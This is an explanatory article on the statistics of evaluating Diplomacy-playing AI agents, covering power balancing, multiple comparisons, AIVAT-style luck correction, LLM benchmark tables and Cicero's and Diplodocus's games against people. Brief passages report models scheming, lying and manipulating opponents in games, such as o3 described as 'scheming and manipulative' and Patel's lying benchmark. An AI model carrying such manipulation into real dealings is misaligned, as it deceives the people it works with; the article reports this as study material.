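An experimenter can easily remove one source of unfairness by having each agent play every power equally often. The win rates in the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected show how much this matters. Suppose agents A and B both play exactly like the average person in those games, and each plays 70 games.

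| Power | Human win rate | A's games | B's games | Balanced design, games for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4.3% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| England | 4.6% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| France | 6.1% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Germany | 5.3% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Italy | 3.6% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Russia | 6.6% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Turkey | 7.2% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| **Expected win rate** | | **5.9%** | **4.9%** | **5.4%** |

Agent A has a win-rate advantage of about one percentage point without playing any better. After 70 games, this hardly matters, since each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Over 7,000 games with the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points, and the advantage would look like a difference in skill.

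Balancing protects against this kind of bias but does little to reduce ordinary noise, because even when an agent's power is assigned at random in each game, differences between the powers account for only about 0.3% of the variance in these win-or-not results.

SearchBot happened to play France 19 times and Italy 14 times in its 116 games against people. When Gray and colleagues gave each power equal weight, its average score rose from 26.6% to 26.9%, a change of about a tenth of a standard error.

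Seven agents can each play every power once in seven games if each agent moves to the next power on a fixed list after every game. The starting order should be randomised for each block of seven games, because otherwise the same agents always follow one another on the list and some pairs are neighbours on the board more often than others. In 100 blocks, or 700 games, each agent plays each power 100 times.

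In another test, Gray and colleagues had expert human players take each power five times against six copies of a bot, for 35 games per bot. The design is balanced, but five games per power are very few. Against SearchBot, the experts averaged 40% as France and nothing as the other six powers, for an overall average of 5.7%. For each power, the expert always faced DipNet first, then the Blueprint, then SearchBot. Practice should have helped most against SearchBot, so the order probably doesn't explain the low score.

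To reduce variation, Duffy and colleagues always had the model under test play France, with the same opponent model in the other six seats. Judging by the human games, fixing the power removes very little variation, though weak language models may depend more on where they start. Fixing the opponents may help more. But a model could be good at playing France and poor at playing Austria, and they list testing only one power as a limitation.

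A researcher can also correct for the powers after the games, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in their Elo ratings for the Diplodocus tournament against people. They estimated that France had the largest advantage, at +59 points, and England the largest disadvantage, at −43. Under their formula, that gap means a player would score about 1.8 times as much with France as an equally skilled player would with England. In the average human scores that Gray and colleagues took from a much larger collection, the ratio is only 1.3 (16.9% to 12.6%), and Turkey ranks first. The tournament had 200 games, so each power's average score had a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points, and part of the estimated advantage is probably noise.

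### Many comparisons and the best of ten prompts

A 5% error rate applies to a single comparison chosen in advance. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. With a standard error of 1 point per agent, as in the 1,000-game population test of Diplodocus, two agents have to differ by about 2.8 points to be told apart in a single comparison, and by about 4.6 points if the comparison is one of 45.

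The same problem arises when a researcher breaks down one agent's results by power. Against people, SearchBot scored 38.0% (±10.1) as England and 14.6% (±7.0) as Turkey, with 16 games for each. These were its best and worst results among the seven powers. Even if the true scores were all equal, seven averages with errors of this size would typically spread over about 23 points, almost exactly the spread observed. Gray and colleagues suggest that SearchBot did particularly well with the central powers (Austria, Germany and Italy), while noting the small sample. Its average with those three was about 11 points higher than with the other four, with a standard error of nearly 7, so chance could easily explain the difference.

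The result can also depend on the comparison group. Chan compared Qin's five wins in the tarot games with its wins in all the other main groups combined, and found a difference that would arise by chance 0.6% of the time. When the comparison was with the control games alone, the figure was 6.4%, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

A researcher can change a language model's prompt in minutes, so it is easy to try many versions. Suppose someone tests ten prompts in 20 games each, and the model's true win rate is one in seven with every prompt. The best-scoring prompt will average 5.4 wins, or 27%, nearly twice the true rate. In 43% of such experiments, it will have at least six wins. If the researcher reports only that prompt's score, the apparent improvement will be due entirely to chance.

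The solution is to choose the prompt with one set of games and measure it with another. In 20 new games, the chosen prompt would average 14.3% again.

Duffy and colleagues report a much larger change. They wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts to stop models from leaving units in place. Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France with the most aggressive prompt, up from three of ten with the original. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two win rates are 60–98% and 11–60%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

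If the best of three prompts had been chosen by win rate, the Bonferroni threshold would be 1.7%, and the result would narrowly miss it. But the prompts were revised to reduce hold orders, so this correction may be too strict. A real improvement seems likely, but ten games per prompt are too few to establish its size.

### Correcting for luck with a value estimate

Researchers can also get more information out of each game by estimating how lucky a player was and subtracting that luck from the score. The general method is called *control variates*. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, write it as

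corrected score = v − c(w − ω),

where *v* is the observed score, *w* is another quantity measured in the same game, ω is the known average of *w*, and *c* is a constant. If *w* came out above its average, the formula adjusts the score accordingly. With the best value of *c*, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original size, where ρ is the correlation between *v* and *w*. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of games required.

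Poker researchers developed a powerful method for reducing the effect of luck on results because matches between people and programs take so long. In one match, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by a margin that poker players consider huge, but the result was still on the edge of statistical significance. The method, introduced in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), corrects for the cards and for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known.

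At each such choice, the method needs the probability σ(a) of every option *a* and an estimate u(a) of how good the position would be afterwards. The correction, in simplified form, is

Σ σ(a)u(a) − u(chosen option).

The correction is the average value before the choice minus the value of what the player actually chose. It is negative after a lucky choice and positive after an unlucky one. The corrections average zero over many games, so adding them to the score doesn't favour anyone, even if the value estimates are poor. Better estimates remove more of the variation. The full method also averages over the private cards that a player with a known strategy could have held.

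In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the typical variation of a single result from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so about a tenth as many hands are needed for the same precision. Correcting only for the cards reduced the variation by 18%. Kim and Sandholm recount that AIVAT later showed the program Pluribus was better than its human opponents, although Pluribus had lost money overall in its test.

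Bakhtin and colleagues used a simpler method related to AIVAT when their Diplomacy agent played against people. They explain it with a small two-player game in which, once the opponent has moved, the agent's random draw between moves gives it 2 points with a 60% chance and −3 points with a 40% chance. The average is zero, so either result is luck. In Diplomacy, they wait until the other players' orders are known, compare the estimated value of the agent's actual orders with the average over the orders it might have drawn, and subtract the difference from the final result.

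In informal test matches, the method roughly halved the variance. It was expected to work best in two-player versions of the game, such as France against Austria. For the seven-player game, the SearchBot and Diplodocus studies report plain average scores.

Nothing obvious prevents a tournament between programs from using the full correction. SearchBot already calculates a probability for each set of orders it considers, and its network estimates every power's final score from the board. Kim and Sandholm note that AIVAT removes more variation as more players' strategies are known, and in such a tournament all seven strategies could be known. Apart from the initial draw of powers, all the correction would have to come from the players' choices.

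This correction is harder to apply to language models. The word probabilities of a hosted model may not be available, and many different replies can lead to the same orders. An experimenter could estimate the probabilities by asking for orders many times in each position, but the repeated requests would cancel much of the saving. In full-press games, every message is also a random choice among a vast number of alternatives.

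A careless researcher can also get a desired result by adjusting the value estimate. Kim and Sandholm took 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment and adjusted the value estimates to make the results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to be winning by about 20 times the margin that poker players regard as immense, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With different adjustments, they could produce apparently overwhelming evidence that a player was winning or that the same player was losing.

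They conclude that researchers should fix the value estimate before seeing the results. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly committed to their correction before assembling the final results against people.

### Replaying a single moment

Duffy and colleagues avoid much of the cost of full games with *Critical State Analysis*. They save the position at an important moment, change one thing, such as the prompt, and replay that phase 30 to 120 times. Providers charge by the token, a piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Each replay uses about 1/80 of the tokens of a full game to 1930, so 120 replays cost about as much as one and a half full games. They put the price of 120 replays at less than $10.

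They used it to find out why models give so many invalid or unsuccessful orders. With Devstral-Small playing all seven powers, three changes to the prompt helped: repeating the possible moves in a short list, explaining support orders with 12 examples, and leaving out the orders from earlier turns. Surprisingly, explaining support orders barely changed how often those orders succeeded, but it made ordinary moves succeed more often. Ten games with each prompt might not have been enough to detect this effect.

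Replays work well for narrowing down a long list of ideas. Testing ten prompts with 120 replays each uses about as many tokens as 15 full games. The researcher can then use the rest of the budget to run full games with the most promising prompt and the original.

But 120 replays of one position are still evidence about one position. They show accurately how a model behaves there, and a different position might give a different answer. If an experimenter uses *m* positions and replays each one *r* times, the variance of the average is

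(variance between positions ÷ m) + (variance between replays ÷ mr).

Suppose a prompt's effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across positions, and single replays of the same position have a standard deviation of 40 points. With 120 replays of one position, the standard error of the prompt's estimated average effect across positions is about 10.6 points, and even unlimited replays of that position would only reduce it to 10. Spreading the same 120 replays evenly over 12 positions reduces it to about 4.7 points.

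The choice of position can also mislead, because a dramatic position may be one the model rarely reaches in its own games. A phase can show whether an order succeeded or a message won over a neighbour, but the consequences of either may come years later. A lie that works in spring 1905 may leave the player without allies in 1908, and capturing a centre under an aggressive prompt may provoke the attack that eliminates the player.

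Chan's results may illustrate how tests of single decisions can differ from tests of full games. In 960 separate decisions, made without memories of earlier games or continuing play against the other states, neither the I Ching nor the tarot readings made the model play more or less cautiously. Yet the dominant states differed between series of full games. Chan attributes this to small differences that grew through memory and interaction, which a test of single decisions would miss. It is also possible that the readings had no effect in the full games either, and the series differed by chance.

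## How do general-purpose language models score?

The most detailed scores for general-purpose language models come from Duffy and colleagues, who had each model play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral. Games ran until the in-game year 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of negotiation per phase. The 20 games cost $15 for the cheapest model, Mistral-Small, and $250 for the most expensive, OpenAI's o3.

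### What the models see and do

The harness takes each model through the same steps before a move:

1. The model exchanges messages with the other players, who all write at the same time. It can write to one player or to everyone.
2. It summarises the negotiations, notes which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them, and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.
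3. It reads a description of the board, a list of possible orders, the orders from earlier turns and its own private diary.
4. It reasons in writing and then returns an order for each unit.

The summary prompt includes a warning that the model won't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so good play depends partly on writing a good summary.

For each unit, the board description gives the nearest enemy units, the nearest supply centres the model doesn't own, and the shortest path to each. The harness calculates these paths separately for armies and fleets. But the list of possible orders includes support only for the model's own units. The model has to work out for itself any order supporting another power's unit, so helping an ally takes more effort than attacking alone.

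Duffy and colleagues used simple prompts for the benchmark to see how models play without coaching, but the standard prompt still tells the model to "expand aggressively" and avoid "passive hold moves".

### The scores

The table gives each model's average Game Score, which combines years survived, supply centres held at the end and a bonus for winning early. The last column gives the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

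| Model | Developer | Game Score | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Meta | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | Cohere | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
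| GPT-4.1-nano | OpenAI | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Mistral | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The table does not include Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, strong models of the time that appear in other experiments by Duffy and colleagues. o3 therefore ranks first only among the 12 models listed.

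The averages don't show how often a model won. An average of 41.2 could mean that o3 usually finished with about 16 centres and never won. If the formula is read literally, it could also mean that o3 won half its games, each in the game year 1920, and finished the others with nine or ten centres.

### What the ± means

Duffy and colleagues don't define the ± in their table. It could be the standard deviation across single games, the standard error of the average, or the margin of a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice the standard error.

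A comparison elsewhere in their paper helps to settle this. They report that o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, with a p-value of 0.79. In other words, if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear 79% of the time. Each reading of the ± implies a different p-value:

| If the ± is… | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation of single games | 1.1 | 0.55 |
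| the standard error | 4.8 | 0.89 |
| the margin of a 95% interval | 2.5 | 0.79 |

Only the 95% interval gives the published value, assuming that Duffy and colleagues used an ordinary test for the difference between two averages.

### Which gaps exceed the noise

If two models' scores have 95% margins of error *a* and *b*, the gap between the scores is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds √(a² + b²). The 1.7-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is not significant, because the threshold for that pair is √(3.1² + 2.7²), or 4.1 points.

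By this test, 44 of the 66 pairs of models differ. The test cannot separate the top six models, from o3 to Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3-235B scores below the top five and above the bottom five, though its lead over Command A barely passes the test. Command A, GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen3-30B and Mistral-Small are too close to rank, and Gemma-3-12B scores below all four.

After a Bonferroni correction for the 66 comparisons, each of the top six models is still significantly ahead of each of the bottom five, although the smallest gap, between Llama-3.3-70B and Command A, is only just significant. This result doesn't depend much on what the ± means, because even if the ± were a standard error, 29 of these 30 gaps would be significant when tested one at a time.

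The benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but doesn't identify the best. If the true gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is 1.7 points, detecting it reliably would take about 240 games per model. o3's games alone would cost about $3,000, at $12.50 each. Separating o3 from Kimi-K2 would take more than 2,000 games per model, if the two differ at all.

### How strong are six copies of Devstral-Small?

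France starts with three centres, and two unowned ones, Spain and Portugal, are nearby. A model that took both, never moved again and survived until 1925 would score 30. The five lowest-scoring models all average within three points of that.

A plan to stop moving would fail against good opponents, who would attack. But Gemma-3-12B seems to have survived almost every game. If the ± on its score is a 95% margin, its single-game scores had a standard deviation of only about 2.3 points. A single elimination before about 1920 would have made the spread larger.

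The opponents were probably too passive to punish weak play. Duffy and colleagues found that many models, especially smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Against such opponents, a high score may mostly show that a model keeps moving, takes territory and writes valid orders. Any game of Diplomacy requires these skills, but they aren't enough to beat players who defend well and form alliances against a leader.

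Duffy and colleagues describe a case study in which Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, did much worse against o3, playing Russia. In 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's home centres, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 had a defensible position but agreed. Russia then moved on Ankara as well, and Turkey lost its last centre in 1905. Kimi-K2's second place in the table is not evidence that it plays well against strong opponents, though a single game can't show that it generally plays badly against them.

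The table would be more useful if it included Devstral-Small playing France against six copies of itself with the same prompts. That score would show how much of the other models' success comes from playing France and how much from playing better than the baseline agent.

### Does Chatbot Arena confirm the ranking?

Duffy and colleagues support their ranking by comparing it with Chatbot Arena's. Visitors to that site send a question to two randomly chosen anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer (Willison, 2025). The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings.

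The correlation between Arena ratings and Game Scores is 0.65, where 1 means a perfect upward straight-line relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. A straight-line fit on Arena ratings therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in Game Scores. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.89.

Most of the correlation between Arena rating and Game Score comes from the difference between two groups. Five models have Arena ratings of 1396 or more, and their Game Scores average 39.2. The other seven have ratings below 1350 and average 33.5. Among those seven, models with higher Arena ratings tend to have lower Game Scores (a correlation of about −0.5), but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

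Luck in the Diplomacy games explains little of the mismatch with Arena ratings. Correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.68. Llama-3.3-70B has the lowest Arena rating in the table, yet it beat five other models by margins larger than the noise.

The Arena ratings may be part of the explanation. Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that the released version of a Llama model ranks lower because Meta hadn't tuned it for the Arena. A model can lose votes because people dislike its style, which matters much less when it is ordering units in Diplomacy.

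The correlation is mild evidence that the benchmark measures something related to general ability. It doesn't show that the benchmark measures strategic ability, because models that follow instructions well would probably do better both in the Arena and in any game that requires correctly formatted orders.

Duffy and colleagues also conclude that larger models play better. The scores in the table broadly fit this conclusion, with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma at the bottom and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small just above it. But Llama-3.3-70B scored higher than Qwen3-235B, which has more than three times as many parameters, and OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

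### How much does the prompt matter?

The three increasingly aggressive prompts that Duffy and colleagues wrote made Mistral-Small hold its units much less often:

| Prompt | Main change | Orders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Tells the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Describes most holds as wasted and failed attacks as useful | 40.8% |
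| Version 3 | Claims that holding never wins, asks which centres the model will capture, and adds examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Moves also succeeded more often with each new version for every model tested. Version 3 changes several things at once, so its effect may come from the examples as much as from the aggressive tone.

Version 3 of the prompt also raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test) and nearly doubled the number of centres the model captured.

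Changing the prompt may matter as much as replacing a weak model with a strong one. A win takes at least 18 centres, so nine wins in ten games with the new prompt mean an average of at least 16. If the original prompt led to about half as many centres, the new one added about eight, or eight points of Game Score before any bonus for early wins. The gap between o3 and Command A on the benchmark is 8.4 points. This comparison is rough, because ten games per prompt leave a lot of uncertainty and Duffy and colleagues don't describe the opponents in this test.

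Prompts can also change how models rank. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (August 2025), models played France over 20 games with basic and aggressive prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the basic prompts, while o3 led overall. GPT-5 played poorly at first but became competitive with the aggressive prompt.

Neither prompt is a completely fair test. A basic prompt shows how a model plays with little help, which puts models that need more help at a disadvantage. An aggressive prompt supplies some of the strategy, so a good score partly reflects the prompt writer's skill. Averaging the two doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on which prompts the researcher includes, just as a population score depends on which opponents are in the pool.

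A researcher could instead report two scores for each model, one with a fixed prompt and one with the best prompt found after the same amount of tuning for every model. The second score would have to come from new games that weren't used for tuning. The company Every, by contrast, invited the public to a tournament with a $1,000 prize, in which people competed by writing prompts for their agents.

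### Invalid orders

Depending on the model, 6% to 14% of the orders in the benchmark were invalid, and the game engine rejected them. One rejected order can ruin an attack that needs several units. If errors were independent, a model with a 6% error rate would give both units valid orders in 88% of two-unit attacks, and a model with a 14% error rate would do so in 74%. For three-unit attacks, the figures would be 83% and 64%.

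Most models also made more errors as their armies grew, because they had more units to track and longer prompts to process. This could make it harder for a model to finish a game it was winning. The exceptions were o3 and its more expensive version, o3-pro, whose errors hardly increased. This may partly explain o3's high score, and it would be an advantage in any task with long, complicated instructions.

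The error rate also depends on the harness. If the harness let models choose only from a numbered list of legal orders, for example, it could eliminate invalid orders altogether. The scores would then reflect strategy more and the ability to read long prompts less. The 30-second limit also matters, because a slow model may run out of time before it finds a better move.

### SPIN-Bench

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on planning puzzles, chess and other board games, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and Diplomacy. It penalizes illegal moves more harshly than the harness that Duffy and colleagues built. A model that proposes illegal moves gets up to ten more tries and then automatically loses the game, whereas in Duffy and colleagues' harness the unit given the illegal order holds its position. A model with good strategy but poor formatting could therefore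 score reasonably well in that harness and very badly in *SPIN-Bench*.

Yao and colleagues varied the number of agents in their Diplomacy games from two to five. These are the results with four agents:

| Model | Centres without negotiation | Centres with negotiation | Successful moves with negotiation | Successful support for others with negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 85% | 0% |
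| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 66% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 65% | 67% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 87% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 37% | 0% |

The centre counts are whole numbers without a margin of error, so each may come from a single game. If so, even o1's drop from 17 centres to 10 once models could negotiate might be due to chance.

An equal split of the 34 centres among four agents would give each 8.5, and most of these models did better than that in at least one setting. But 17 centres with four agents is a weaker result than 17 in a seven-player game, where an equal share is less than five.

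One of the benchmark's main findings is that models gained fewer centres as the number of agents grew, which Yao and colleagues see as a sign that models struggle with complex interactions. Some of this decline is to be expected, because an equal share falls from 17 centres with two agents to 6.8 with five. The fall in the accuracy of the models' orders is better evidence that they struggle, because accuracy doesn't have to drop when more players join.

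Models with a higher share of successful moves didn't always finish with more centres. In the games with negotiation, GPT-4o finished with the most centres even though only 62% of its moves succeeded, while o1-preview had an 87% success rate but finished with 11 centres. A model can raise its success rate by moving only into empty provinces, while a strong player often makes attacks that may fail.

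Before the full games, Yao and colleagues tested what the models understood about the board. Nearly all could say where units were and which provinces were neighbours. They did much worse when asked which provinces a power could attack and how much support it would need. The harness that Duffy and colleagues used gives the model some of this information by listing nearby enemies and possible support, so a good score with that harness doesn't show that the model could work it out for itself.

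The SPIN-Bench table and the table by Duffy and colleagues have no models in common, so neither can be used to check the other's rankings. Yao and colleagues also left Diplomacy out of SPIN-Bench's overall average because few models played it well.

### Mixed games and newer models

In June 2025, Every used a more demanding format in which seven different models played each game, so a model could face several strong opponents at once. Every describes o3 as scheming and manipulative, while Claude often chose peace over victory.

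This format is closer to a normal game between people, but ranking models with it takes many more games. Every's 18 models can form 31,824 different groups of seven, even before assigning powers. Giving each model just 20 games would take at least 52 games in total, and the results would still be noisy because both the opponents and the powers would vary. A few mixed games are therefore better for learning how models behave than for deciding which is strongest.

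CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a later table that includes models from the end of 2025, lists 15 models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is first at 60%, followed by OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-4-Fast at 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 57%. The smallest model, AFM-4.5B, is last at 31%.

CodeSOTA labels these figures "performance" without defining the term or giving the line-ups, the number of games or a margin of error. The figures average 49.5%. If the 15 models played one another and the seven players in each game shared one point, the average share would be 14.3%, so the figures can't be shares of that kind. They would fit comparisons of two models at a time, but the models may also have played weaker opponents, or the figures may be on some other scale.

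The table also uses the best public result for each model, which favours models with several results. Settings may also affect the scores. The entry "GPT-5-Minimal" appears to be GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to the minimum, so its 54% is probably a poor guide to what GPT-5 can do with more reasoning.

Five models appear both in this table and in the one by Duffy and colleagues:

| Model | Game Score | Diplomacy Arena |
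|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 58% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 57% |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 45% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 | 38% |

The two tables rank the five models in the same order, except that Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are swapped. Two random orderings of five models would agree this well only about 4% of the time. This agreement is a little surprising because the models' Game Scores are too close to tell apart. If the two tables come from independent games, the order Duffy and colleagues found may be more accurate than their error margins alone suggest. The agreement is much weaker evidence of this if the tables share games or a harness.

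All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to newer models. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to outlast a good team that doesn't know who its enemies are. Patel describes models working together on inventive secret schemes and exposing other players' schemes, though they still had trouble with long-term strategy. Teams in that game are fixed, so success there doesn't carry over directly to Diplomacy, where any ally may become an enemy. But Patel's account suggests that the poor social play Yao and colleagues saw in older models may no longer be typical.

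Anyone can still test a new model against the opponents that Duffy and colleagues used, because Devstral-Small's weights are public and downloaded copies stay the same. However, the best new models may not be able to score much higher than o3. If the scoring program gives no extra credit for early wins, a model that won every game with 18 centres would average 43, less than two points above o3. Stronger opponents would leave more room for improvement, but o3 would have to play against them too before anyone could compare its score with a new model's.

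## What do games against people add?

A program that does well against other programs may do badly against people, who have different habits and sometimes hold grudges. Testing this takes a lot of human time, so there are few results. The most detailed results come from two tests in 2022, one with messages and one without.

### Cicero's league

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games, each against six people, and faced 82 different people overall. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took up to two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

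Games ended after 1908 unless somebody won sooner, as Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A solo winner scored 100%, and players in a draw got their sum-of-squares scores.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as more than double the human average, but the second figure follows from the first because the six opponents share the rest of the score. Any lone agent that averages more than 25% therefore scores more than twice its opponents' average. An average player would get 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

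The players did not know they were facing a program. The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told the players about Cicero until the research was over. Nobody wrote anything during the games to suggest they had noticed, though one player said in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot.

The short turns may have helped Cicero. A person who talks to all six opponents has about 50 seconds for each. Cicero had a separate machine for each conversation and another to update its orders, and it could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also made players less likely to notice its mistakes, and they expect games with longer negotiations to be harder for it.

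Players disagree about whether the fixed end date helped Cicero. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it did. A reader replied that it probably hurt Cicero, because the program handles the endgame well and would have gained from a few more game years.

Cicero also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league. Each participant could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This rule favours frequent players, since someone who plays six games can discard their three worst results.

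### Where the "top 10%" comes from

Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Brown and colleagues list every player's average score and number of games with Cicero, so the ranking can be repeated with other minimums:

| Minimum number of games | Cicero's rank | Participants | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10th | 83 | 12.0% |
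| 2 | 4th | 46 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 3rd | 34 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 2nd | 19 | 10.5% |

Cicero ranks close to the top tenth whatever minimum number of games is used. But most of its 82 opponents played very few games, as 37 met Cicero once and 12 met it twice. Of the nine people with a higher average than Cicero, six had played only one game.

There is only weak evidence that anyone was better than Cicero. The strongest comes from a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games, 9.3 points above Cicero's average. If results varied from game to game about as much as they did for Diplodocus in its own tournament, the standard error is about 4.5 points for Cicero's average and about 8.5 for this player's. The gap is then roughly one standard error of the difference.

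The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* takes the ranking to mean that around 10% of Cicero's opponents beat it, and concludes that it plays at a human rather than superhuman level. That conclusion is reasonable, but the ranking compares averages, so it doesn't show how often someone finished ahead of Cicero in a single game.

### The Diplodocus tournament

The no-press tournament was larger, with 200 games and 62 people, from beginners to experts. Bakhtin and colleagues entered BRBot, DORA and the two versions of Diplodocus in 50 games each. Each game had one of these agents and six people, who knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which one.

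The human players had five minutes per turn and received an hourly wage regardless of their results. Paying them this way removed a reason to collude, but it also meant that nobody earned more by playing well.

The table shows the eight highest-rated participants among the 43 who played at least five games, along with DORA.

| Rank | Participant | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
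| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 7 | Human | 102 | 18% ± 8 | 8 |
| 8 | Human | 96 | 17% ± 3 | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above an average player. Two people had higher averages, but one (35%) played only two games and the other (29%) played only one.

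The order at the top is uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues give no error estimates for the ratings, but an error of 4 percentage points in an average score of 27% corresponds to about 35 rating points. The difference between two such ratings then has a standard error of about 50 points, and first and sixth place are 62 points apart. Reliably separating true averages of 27% and 23% would take roughly 800 games per agent. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot.

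The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, so games finished between 1909 and 1911 more often than the players had been told to expect. The agents had trained on the announced odds too, so it is hard to say whom this helped.

The four agents finished in nearly the same order as in the population test. This is some evidence that a pool of human-like programs can stand in for people in no-press games.

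### What people do that programs don't

Programs are a much poorer substitute for people when players exchange messages. Brown and colleagues tested each version of Cicero in 280 games against six copies of an agent that imitates human orders and messages. The standard version scored 32.0%, while a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. Removing the filters that catch nonsense did not lower the score.

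In the human games that the imitators learned from, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be friends. The imitators therefore became friendly towards anyone who wrote to them a lot, almost regardless of what the messages said. People would presumably notice that the messages were nonsense. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made almost no difference (15.7%, compared with 14.3%).

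People also play by their own conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues had concluded from games between programs that DORA played very differently from people, and its 32nd place in the tournament fits that. One expert who reviewed its games thought it tried to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do.

Cicero learned from human play and used messages, but it coordinated less well than people did. In the league games that Brown and colleagues analysed, it took part in 2.6 matched support moves per game, in which one power supported a move that another actually made, compared with 3.5 for people. Cicero's figure would have been 2.1 with the orders it had planned before any messages.

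Another difference is that people hold grudges. *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy* (2026) observes that emotions and perceptions bias how people play, so they don't always form the alliances that would serve them best. Andrew Goff, a world champion who helped to develop Cicero, says in Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* that many people become "motivated by revenge" and that Cicero never does. Not seeking revenge may be a strength, but an agent still has to expect it from others. The same expert who reviewed DORA's games noticed that DORA, playing as Turkey, kept expecting Russia not to attack, and thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness.

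People may also treat a player differently if they think it is a machine. In earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, though they often couldn't. Brown and colleagues give this behavior as a reason for not telling Cicero's opponents about the agent. Hiding the agent tests its play more fairly, but the league can't show how well Cicero would do among people who knew what it was. The Diplodocus tournament comes closer to testing that, since everyone knew a program was present.

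Neither test shows much about how people adapt to an agent over repeated games. Players in the league couldn't see each other's usernames during a game, so even someone who met Cicero 11 times couldn't easily learn its habits or hold an old betrayal against it. In the Diplodocus tournament, people played an average of about 19 games each, but against four agents whose identities were hidden.

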